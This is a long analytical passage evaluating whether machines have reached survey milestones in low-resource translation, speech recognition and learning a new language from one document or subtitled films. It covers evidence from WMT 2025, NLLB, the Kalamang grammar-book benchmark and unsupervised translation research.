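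The transcription and read-aloud milestones don't name a language or require more than one, so a machine that does either task in English alone meets that milestone. The comparison with a typical human only makes sense in a language the listener knows, because a typical human can't transcribe most languages at all. This is a reason not to read "human speech" as speech in every language. The transcription question does require a variety of accents, which includes a Nigerian accent in English but not Hausa.

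### How a machine learns from little text

Much of a system's ability to translate a small language comes from training on bigger ones. A network trained on many languages can use the same internal numbers for words with similar meanings or spellings. Bhojpuri shares its script and much of its vocabulary with Hindi, so some of what a system learns from Hindi also applies to Bhojpuri. Alastruey and colleagues found surprisingly good translations for some languages with fewer than a thousand translated sentences. These seemed to be languages very similar to a well-resourced one.

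Transfer also causes systems to make a characteristic mistake, writing in a better-resourced language instead of the target language. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems in the 2025 WMT contest often answered in Swahili when asked to translate into Maasai, which is spoken in the same region but belongs to a different language family. Some of the translations into Marathi were partly or mostly in Hindi.

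Another source of data is translated sentences that nobody has labeled as translations. To find them, engineers train an encoder that places sentences with the same meaning close together, whatever their language, and then search the web for close pairs. Closeness alone is a poor guide, because a stock sentence like "Click here for more" is close to thousands of others. A common method therefore compares the similarity of sentences *x* and *y* with the average similarity of each to its nearest neighbors:

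score(x, y) = cos(x, y) / ((m(x) + m(y)) / 2)

Here cos(x, y) is the similarity of the two sentences, and m(x) is the average similarity of x to its nearest neighbors in the other language. A pair with a similarity of 0.80 scores 1.33 if its neighborhood averages 0.60. A pair with a similarity of 0.85 scores only 1.04 if its neighborhood averages 0.82, so the first pair is more likely to be a translation.

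Mining needs pages with the same content in both languages, and these are rare for small languages. Meta's own mining for its newest system produced only about 100,000 sentence pairs, in about 60 languages. Back-translation, which had also supplied nearly all of CUBBITT's Czech news, produced around 135 million sentences in over 2,000 languages. The method suits low-resource languages because the machine only has to translate them into English, and machines tend to translate from such languages better than into them. But it requires existing human-written text in the small language, and the machine must translate that text well enough for the English to be useful.

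Language models can also use examples without any further training. *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026) puts many translated examples in the model's prompt. It selects them with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words. For a sentence about a flooded bridge, the prompt would include existing translations about floods and bridges.

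For speech, the equivalent of plain text is audio without a transcript. The wav2vec method hides stretches of a recording and trains a network to pick the real missing piece from a set of decoys. This is called self-supervised learning, because the right answers come from the recording itself. To choose well, the network has to learn which sounds the language uses and how they follow one another. Engineers then need far less transcribed speech to teach it which letters go with which sounds.

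### Translation: many more languages, few of them good

NLLB-200, which Meta released in 2022 as part of its No Language Left Behind project, translates between 200 languages. To get human ratings they could compare across languages, its developers used the XSTS scale from *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022). Raters see a source sentence and its translation and score the pair from 1 to 5, mainly on whether the translation keeps the meaning (*No Language Left Behind*, 2022). A sentence's score is the one that most raters gave, and a language's score is the average over its sentences.

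Raters for one language may be stricter than those for another, so all of them also score a shared set of translations into English. Suppose the shared set averages 3.5 across all groups, but the Hausa raters give it an average of 3.2. A simple correction would add 0.3 to the Hausa raters' other scores.

XSTS is a sensible way to find out which languages a system handles worst, but it is much less useful for judging parity because the raters score only machine translations. *IndicTrans2* used it for 16 South Asian languages, from Hindi and Bengali to Bodo and Santali, and most scored close to 4. An untrained bilingual's translations of the same sentences might have scored 3.8 or 4.7, and without that number we can't tell whether the machine was as good. A sentence that three raters score 4, 4 and 2 also counts as a 4, even if only the third rater noticed a missing "not".

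Meta's successor to NLLB-200 covers eight times as many languages. The table gives automatic scores from Alastruey and colleagues for both systems and for GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI. The scores use ChrF++, which measures how many short runs of letters and words a machine translation shares with a human one. These scores have no human baseline.

| System | Into English: high-resource | Into English: low | Into English: extremely low | From English: high-resource | From English: low | From English: extremely low |
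|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Meta system (8 billion parameters) | 65.1 | 38.7 | 27.6 | 60.7 | 30.8 | 18.8 |
| NLLB-200 | 61.5 | 32.1 | 25.5 | 62.9 | 24.6 | 17.5 |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion parameters) | 64.6 | 33.6 | 25.4 | 63.6 | 26.0 | 16.0 |

Scores for different output languages aren't strictly comparable, but the scores for translation into English share an output language and still fall by more than half. Scores differ much less between systems than between groups of languages.

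The Meta team also estimated how many languages each system can translate into English. They had each system translate Bible passages from 1,560 languages and converted an automatic score into a predicted human rating. Their "passable" standard roughly means conveying the core meaning of a sentence more often than not. The two main versions of the new system meet it in an estimated 440 and 416 languages, and NLLB-200 in 221. At the higher "good" standard, all three pass in about 130. Over four years of work, the estimated number of languages with passable translation into English roughly doubled, while the number with good translation stayed about the same.

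Even those numbers may overstate the systems' quality. The Bible is one of the main training texts, and the team tested on the Gospel of John. They chose it because it is the least like the other Gospels, but its style and vocabulary still resemble those of the training text. Translating into the small languages is harder. Most systems produced nearly random output beyond 300 or 400 languages, while Meta's did so only beyond about 1,200. Output that is better than random can still be far worse than a bilingual person's translation.

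### Bhojpuri and Maasai in the 2025 contest

The 2025 WMT contest had professional translations and human raters for two low-resource languages. The table shows some of the scores, out of 100, that Kocmi and colleagues report for translation from English.

| Translation | Bhojpuri | Maasai |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 9.8 |
| Professional | 92.6 | 9.6 |
| Claude 4 | 83.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.8 | – |
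| NLLB-200 | 75.6 | – |

The Bhojpuri result is the best evidence that machine translation can match human translators in a language with little data. Gemini was significantly better than the professional translator, and Algharb, the small model that won in Chinese, tied with them. The four raters were bilingual native speakers, and their scores correlated at 0.85, much higher than for Chinese or Japanese. They gave one system 1.7 out of 100, so they did not rate every system highly. NLLB-200 trailed the professional by 17 points, which shows how much of the progress since 2022 has come from general language models.

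There are reasons to be careful with the Bhojpuri result. The organizers normally check their human translations with language models, but they left Bhojpuri out because nobody has shown that such checks work for it, so the professional translation may have been weak. The test also covered only one translation direction. Finally, Bhojpuri benefits from its closeness to Hindi. Hausa belongs to the same language family as Arabic, but the two are far too different for a system to borrow much.

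Gemini's Maasai translation was also rated significantly better than the human one, so Maasai is officially among the nine language pairs in which a machine beat the human. But both translations scored under 10, which Kocmi and colleagues describe as largely unusable, and the raters' scores correlated at only 0.17. The professional translator may have done a terrible job, or the raters may have objected to the dialect or spelling. In either case the result isn't evidence of parity, which leaves eight wins.

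The 2026 WMT contest won't fill the gap for the biggest of these languages. WMT planned to add Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, which together have well under a million speakers, but not Hausa or Bhojpuri. Money is probably part of the reason, since translators and raters have to be paid and the sponsors include a Ladin institute and a council for Ligurian heritage.

### Speech in low-resource languages

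Meta reported that the largest version of its 2025 recognizer had a character error rate below 10% in 78% of its languages. This is an automatic score, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, and it can look better than the transcript reads. If a tenth of letters were wrong at random, the share of five-letter words with at least one mistake would be

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Mistakes usually cluster in a few words, so the real share would be lower, but a character error rate just under 10% could still easily mean a word error rate of 20% or 30%. Meta's figure also doesn't compare the system with human listeners. The comparisons with listeners in noise that bear on the transcription milestone used English, German and Arabic, so we don't know how a recognizer compares with a Hausa speaker listening in a noisy Kano market.

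There is even less evidence about how well machines read aloud in these languages. In 2023 Meta released speech synthesizers for over 1,100 languages, trained largely on recordings of the New Testament. A voice trained on a few dozen hours of such recordings may be understandable and useful, but nobody seems to have compared one with a voice actor. The experiments with cloned voices used English, Spanish, Japanese and Mandarin.

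### Why it is hard to measure

FLORES is the most widely used translation test for these languages. According to *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), it began with Nepali and Sinhala in 2019, grew to 101 languages with professional translations of 3,001 English sentences, and then expanded to 200 languages. The developers included a language only if its translations scored above 90% for quality, according to *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021).

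The FLORES translations still contained mistakes. *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024) describes how native speakers reviewed and corrected the Hausa, Northern Sotho, Xitsonga and isiZulu translations. It also lists problems that users had reported in other languages. The "Cantonese" sentences included Mandarin in traditional characters, and the Moroccan Arabic ones were nearly identical to Standard Arabic. A system that writes real Cantonese scores lower against those Mandarin sentences than one that writes Mandarin.

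FLORES has another weakness that corrections can't remove. All its sentences were originally written in English, so a test of translation from Hausa uses Hausa that was itself translated from English. Toral and colleagues found that Microsoft's 2018 system did better against human translators on text translated into Chinese than on text originally written in Chinese.

Automatic measures cannot replace human judgment in low-resource languages. WMT normally combines several trained measures with ratings from language models, but for Bhojpuri and Maasai it used only ChrF++ because it did not know how reliable the others were. Automatic measures can also give high scores to fluent text in the wrong language. The Meta team had to adjust nearly all its scores with a program that identifies the language, and it says none of its automatic measures can show whether text in a small language is grammatical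 or natural.

Spelling differences can also make scores unfair. Lombard and Sardinian have several competing spellings, and FLORES didn't specify which it used. If a speech recognizer identifies a Lombard word correctly but spells it differently from the reference, the word counts as an error, as it would for a human listener. Serbian has a settled writing system, but it uses two standard alphabets. Some raters in the 2025 contest marked every word as wrong when a translation used the Latin one, then gave those passages scores anywhere from 10 to 90.

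Bilingual people can also be hard to find. Alastruey and colleagues describe a common pattern in which older people speak the small language well, along with the country's official language, while their grandchildren have moved to the city and speak English better than the family language. In such cases few people are fluent in both the small language and English, so the team paired some languages with Spanish or another regional language instead. This is less of a problem for Hausa, which has tens of millions of native speakers and a large educated population in Nigeria. A comparison with untrained bilinguals would be quite feasible there if someone funded it.

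### How many popular languages have good evidence?

Nobody has published a comparison of current systems with untrained bilinguals for any of the twenty or so most widely spoken languages besides English. If beating a professional translation counts as indirect evidence, the 2025 WMT contest provides it for Mandarin, Russian and German (from Czech). Egyptian Arabic also qualifies if losing to the professional by 1.5 points counts as translating "about as well". The professional won by more in Japanese. WMT scored Hindi, Bengali, Indonesian, Marathi, Turkish and Vietnamese only automatically, so the evidence of parity is now better for Bhojpuri than for Hindi.

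Three or four languages out of twenty is not most, so the translation milestone remains unmet on the strict reading. The lenient reading allows inference from similar languages with similar amounts of data. Machines beat the professional in Czech, and there is no particular reason to expect them to do worse in Spanish, French and Portuguese, which have more text. Adding Hindi, Indonesian, Turkish and a few others that also have a lot of text gives a clear majority of the twenty, even if machines fail completely in Hausa, so the lenient date of 2024 or 2025 stands.

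The verdict on translation would be much less secure if "popular" meant every language with at least as many speakers as Czech. Roughly ninety languages qualify, including Yoruba, Amharic, Sundanese and Maithili, and machines would have to match an untrained bilingual in at least 46 of them. They may well do so already, given the result for Bhojpuri, but there is too little public evidence to say. The verdicts on transcription and reading aloud are the same under any of these interpretations, because each milestone requires only one language.

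## Translating a new language from one document or from subtitled films

In 2025 Gemini translated English into Bhojpuri better than a professional did, after training on an unknown amount of Bhojpuri. Such a result doesn't count towards either milestone, because one requires a system to learn the language from a single bilingual document and the other from subtitled films.

### What the system may learn from

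In the bilingual-document milestone, the document contains every word of the new text, so much of the remaining difficulty is grammar. Suppose the document contains these sentences in an invented language.

| Invented language | English |
|---|---|
| *mira dun* | The woman sleeps |
| *miran tok sel* | The child sees the woman |
| *seln paf dor* | The man greets the child |

The new text is *seln tok mira*. Translating it word by word in the same order gives "The child sees the woman." A machine that has learned that *-n* marks the person being seen or greeted produces the correct translation, "The woman sees the child." A difficult language may have hundreds of such rules, and the document may illustrate some of them only once.

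The machine has to translate as well as a team of human experts, who presumably work from the same document. This may be easier than it sounds, because if the document is too short for anyone to work out the grammar, the experts will translate badly too. The question doesn't specify how long the document is, or what the machine may know about other languages. Experts would certainly use what they know about other languages, so it seems fair to let the machine do the same. Jean-François Champollion, for example, deciphered hieroglyphs using the Rosetta Stone, other inscriptions and Coptic, a later form of Egyptian.

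The subtitle milestone explicitly allows the use of existing data for other languages, and it provides unlimited films instead of one document. It sets no standard of quality, so a rough translation might be enough to meet it.

### Kalamang from a grammar book

Machine Translation from One Book, a benchmark that Garrett Tanzer and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the established test closest to the bilingual-document milestone. Models translate between English and Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in western New Guinea. Sebastian Ruder's newsletter *True Zero-shot MT* explains that the benchmark uses Kalamang because the language is nearly absent from the text that language models train on, uses the Latin alphabet, and has no close relative with many speakers whose text could help a model.

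*Cartridges* (2025), a paper on handling long inputs, lists the materials as a comprehensive grammar, a bilingual word list and 375 sentence pairs. The linguist Eline Visser wrote the grammar, which is about 500 pages long and contains over a thousand translated examples.

Tanzer, who is not a native speaker of Kalamang, set the human standard by learning to translate the language himself. He read the grammar for more than ten hours and then worked through the test over several weeks, looking things up in the sentence pairs and on the internet.

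The usual score is chrF, which is chrF++ without the matching of whole words. If *P* is the share of the machine's short runs of letters that also occur in the human version, and *R* is the share of the human version's runs that the machine reproduced,

chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

A translation with a *P* of 60% and an *R* of 50% scores about 52 out of 100. The formula gives more weight to *R*, so leaving text out lowers the score more than adding extra text does.

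| Translator | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Tanzer | 57.0 | 51.6 |
| Best model in the original paper (2023) | 45.8 | 44.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 59.1 | – |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 58.2 | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 50.8 | 46.7 |
| Small Qwen3 model with special training (2026) | 34.6 | 38.4 |

The first two scores into English are from the original paper. The first four into Kalamang are from *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), by Shaw, Mee and colleagues, who ran GPT-4.1 themselves and elsewhere in the paper give its score as 56.6. Scores in different columns aren't comparable because the output is in different languages.

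Gemini 1.5 Pro could fit the whole grammar into its input, unlike the models of 2023, because it accepted up to a million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Google claimed that the model had learned to translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person using the same materials. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* compared this to the recurring headline claims of human parity. Gemini's two-point lead is consistent with a tie, since Shaw and colleagues put the margin of error on GPT-4.1's score at about three points either way.

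More material doesn't always help. On Meta's *Llama 4* benchmark page, the larger model, Maverick, scored 54.0 when translating into Kalamang with half the book and 50.8 with all of it. Its score for translating into English hardly changed. Nobody seems to have published a Kalamang score for the leading models of 2026, so the table probably understates what the best labs can do.

The newest result comes from much smaller models. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, tried to teach the general skill of using notes on an unfamiliar language. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on eleven other languages or dialects. For each sentence, the prompt supplied dictionary entries, a few similar sentences with translations, and two passages from a grammar. The model wrote several translations, and a program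 scored each one with chrF. Training then made the model more likely to produce the translations that scored above the average for that sentence.

This raised the model's score for translating into Kalamang from 25.6 to 34.6, although it had never trained on Kalamang. Averaged over five unfamiliar languages, the score rose from 18 to 27. Ordinary training on the correct translations lowered that average to 9, apparently because the model memorized its training languages and became worse at using the notes. So a lab can train a model to learn new languages from little material using only languages that already have data. No frontier lab has reported doing this at full scale.

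### Examples or explanations?

Google's announcement suggested that a model could read a grammar and apply the rules, much as a linguist would. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested this by separating the translated examples and word pairs in Visser's book, which made up less than a fifth of the text, from the explanations. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and scored its translations with chrF++.

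| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |

Adding the book's explanations to the examples did not improve translation into English. Translation into Kalamang scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples alone, but the gap fell to 0.7 when the researchers laid the examples out neatly with word-by-word notes. They could also predict the scores from the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt, so the explanations may have helped mainly by including a few more Kalamang words.

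Aycock and colleagues also trained a small version of Meta's NLLB translation system on the examples. After an hour of training on one graphics processor, it scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the entire book. It did worse translating into English, scoring 28.6.

Later work mostly agrees with them. Shaw and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored 56.7 with sentence pairs and 58.2 when they added the grammar, a difference well within the margin of error. They also describe a study of 16 languages in which GPT-4 Turbo usually translated better with a dictionary and examples than with the full grammar book. When Šnajdr and colleagues left out the grammar passages, their model's score for translating Kalamang into English fell by only 0.2 points. Leaving out the example sentences lowered the score by 9 points, and leaving out the dictionary lowered it by 7.

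The best reply is that models can use explanations under the right conditions. Šnajdr and colleagues cite work by Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot in which language models learned something about constructed languages from grammatical descriptions, and much more after training on worked reasoning. The improvement didn't carry over well to complex grammar. Aycock and colleagues themselves found that adding a summary of Kalamang's grammatical features to the examples helped Gemini judge which of two sentences was grammatical. Their claim is about translation, and they tested it on models from 2024 that didn't reason at length before answering.

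This dispute matters a lot for the idea that a grammar book can replace translated text, but much less for the milestone, which doesn't supply a grammar. If most of the gain comes from translated examples, it comes from the kind of material the milestone allows. The importance of vocabulary also helps the machine, because the survey's definition guarantees that the document contains every word it needs.

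But the same finding doesn't show whether models work out grammar for themselves. Experts with a single document would compare sentences, write down rules and test them on the rest of it. A model that gets its score mostly from recognizing words may choose the right nouns and verbs but still confuse subject and object.

### How far Kalamang is from the survey's case

The benchmark's material is much richer than one document. A linguist chose the grammar's examples to illustrate the important constructions, matched each to its translation and compiled a word list. The two language versions of a newly discovered document might not even match sentence by sentence.

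Aycock and colleagues tested one prompt that comes closer to the survey's case, with 1,239 sentence pairs from the book but no explanations, notes or word list. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 33.1 when translating into English with this prompt, compared with 46.6 when it also had the word list and 400 more pairs. So most of the benchmark's extra material helps, even if the explanations don't. Unlike the survey's document, these sentences didn't contain every word in the test.

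The benchmark's human standard is also different, with one dedicated learner instead of the team of experts the survey requires. Aycock and colleagues object that he could learn from the test while taking it, and that he rated both his own translations and the models' in Google's evaluation. They also describe the test as 50 short, easy sentences in each direction.

Shaw and colleagues came closer to testing an expert. They asked a linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri, a language of about ten million people in and around northeastern Nigeria, to translate 102 English sentences into it using a grammar and a dictionary. GPT-4.1 translated the same sentences using either the whole grammar or just its examples. Native speakers then translated the Kanuri back into English. A reader compared each sentence that the linguist or the model had translated with a version that a native speaker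 had translated, and chose the one closer to the original.

The linguist won about one comparison in seven, and so did GPT-4.1 when given the examples. When given the full grammar, GPT-4.1 won about one in ten. The model and the trained linguist were therefore about equally good, and both were far worse than native speakers. In one case, the model turned advice that "it's best to stay away" from a person shouting in public into advice about meetings. The comparison includes only one linguist, and GPT-4.1 may have seen some Kanuri in training. The comparison is still the best reason to think the survey's experts might not be very hard to match.

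The milestone requires translation into English. Tanzer scored 51.6 in that direction, about five points more than Llama 4 Maverick, and Shaw and colleagues didn't test their linguist in it. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) points out that translating into a well-resourced language is easier because the model can already write sensible sentences in it. But a fluent translation can hide a complete failure to understand the original. Šnajdr and colleagues give the example of a Kalamang sentence meaning "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold". Without notes, one of their models wrote that Rustam and somebody else were eating the food. With notes, the model trained with reinforcement learning wrote "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold."

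Finally, Kalamang no longer counts as a newly discovered language for a machine, because over 3,000 translated sentences are available and the grammar is free to download. *SIEVE* (2026), which uses the benchmark, prints no examples from it, to avoid leaking them into future training data. Leakage probably didn't inflate the early results much, because the models did badly without the materials. GPT-4.1 scored only 17.4 when translating into Kalamang from memory. Anyone testing a model from 2026 would need to repeat that check or use a language invented for the test and kept offline.

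An undeciphered script would satisfy the "newly discovered" condition better than Kalamang, but nobody could check the translations. Work in that direction is at an early stage. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a network trained only on artificial sequences. Its predictions of what comes next improve as it reads Wikipedia in any of six languages. It works with up to a million bytes, or about 200,000 English words, far more than most ancient inscriptions provide. It also only predicts text, which isn't the same as understanding it. The paper lists undeciphered scripts as future work.

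On the strict reading, machines have not met the bilingual-document milestone and could not do so before the end of 2026. On the lenient reading, they probably haven't met it either, because no public result meets its main conditions, which are a single document and a comparison with a team. This verdict could easily be wrong, because the models with published scores are more than a year old or very small, and a leading lab has little commercial reason to run the test. A good result from a 2026 model on an invented language, with one bilingual document and a few linguists as competitors, would reverse it. The delay is consistent with the 2016 respondents' forecasts, since their aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2033 and the median fixed-probabilities answer was 2036.

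### From subtitles to meaning

If the actors speak the new language, each subtitle matches a stretch of sound with its text. Engineers already train speech recognizers on such pairs, as OpenAI did with transcribed audio from the web, so learning to transcribe the language should be fairly routine. The subtitles also provide a lot of text, 80 million words if there are 10,000 films with 8,000 words of dialogue each. But the sound and text don't show what any word means, so a machine could transcribe *seln tok mira* perfectly without being able to identify that it involves a woman and a child.

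This reading fits the survey's wording better than English films with translated subtitles, in which the machine would never hear the new language.

Unsupervised translation is one way to get from text to meaning. A system learns from separate collections of text in two languages, using the fact that words with the same meaning have similar neighbors in both. The French for "Monday" tends to appear near the French for "Tuesday" and "meeting", as in English, so a program can roughly match the two vocabularies by their patterns of use.

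Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, trained a network to convert sentences from two languages into a shared numerical representation and to reconstruct them in either language. Trained without any translated sentences, it scored 15.1 BLEU on a standard English–French test and 32.8 on Multi30k, a dataset of short photograph descriptions.

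Five months later, *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Lample, Ott and colleagues, 2018) raised the English–French score to 28.1. Its systems start from a rough match between the languages and use a language model to make the output more natural. They then repeat back-translation in both directions as the translations improve. The best English–French score that Metaculus cites for 2017 is 40.56, from a system trained on human translations. French and English are an easy pair because they have a shared alphabet, many similar words and plenty of similar news, all of which a new language might lack.

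Another approach uses data for other languages, which the survey allows. Engineers train one network to translate between languages that have translated text, and also to fill in missing words in every language, including the new one. The network learns to represent all the languages in a similar way, so it can translate a language for which it has seen no translations. Google Research's *Unlocking Zero-Resource Machine Translation to Support New Languages in Google Translate* describes how Google used this method to add 24 languages, including Bhojpuri, in 2022. This is very close to the text half of the subtitle milestone, because the network had translations for other languages and only ordinary text for the new ones.

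Films also have pictures. If a dog is visible in 2% of all scenes but in 40% of the scenes where somebody says a particular word, that word may well mean "dog" or something related, such as "bark". Pictures are much less useful for words like "although" or "yesterday", and characters often talk about things that aren't on screen. Still, a few hundred words learned this way could provide a starting point for matching the rest of the vocabulary.

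### The nearest experiments with speech

Researchers have translated speech with less help than the subtitles would give. In *Towards Unsupervised Speech-to-Text Translation*, Chung, Weng and colleagues (2018) used speech in one language and unrelated text in another, without transcripts or translations. Their system matches spoken words with written words in the other language, translates word by word, and then improves the result with a language model. They report BLEU scores comparable to those of systems trained directly on translated speech, although such systems were still fairly new in 2018.

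*Simple and Effective Unsupervised Speech Translation* (2022) combines two methods that work without labeled data. Unsupervised speech recognition turns the speech into text, and unsupervised translation then translates the text. The researchers either run the two in sequence or use their output to train a single network. With subtitled films, a lab could replace the unsupervised recognizer with an ordinary one, which should pass fewer errors to the translator.

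*Towards speech-to-text translation without speech recognition* (Bansal, Kamper and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that used Spanish telephone calls with English translations but no transcripts. The program grouped repeated sounds, linked the groups to English words, and translated some of the content words. In the survey's case, the machine instead has transcripts but no translations.

None of these experiments used films, so none meets the subtitle milestone's conditions. No published system appears to have learned to translate speech in a new language from same-language subtitles plus data for other languages. On the strict reading, the milestone is unmet, and the earliest date is the end of 2026. Levermore also counted it as unmet in 2023.

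On the lenient reading, machines probably met the milestone in 2021 or 2022, if a rough but useful translation is enough. The hard part is learning to translate a language without existing translations, which Google's system had done for 24 written languages by 2022. A lab of Google's size could have added a speech recognizer trained on subtitles in well under a year. The range starts in 2021 to allow for the time Google needed to build its system.

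Two good objections to this date are that Google collected its text from the web, which may contain stray translations that a film wouldn't, and that Bhojpuri could benefit from its closeness to Hindi. The milestone is unmet even on the lenient reading if "a new language" must have no well-resourced relatives, or if the translation must be as good as a fluent bilingual's, but the survey's wording requires neither. In 2016, the milestone had an even chance of being met by 2026 according to both the aggregate forecast and the median fixed-probabilities respondent.
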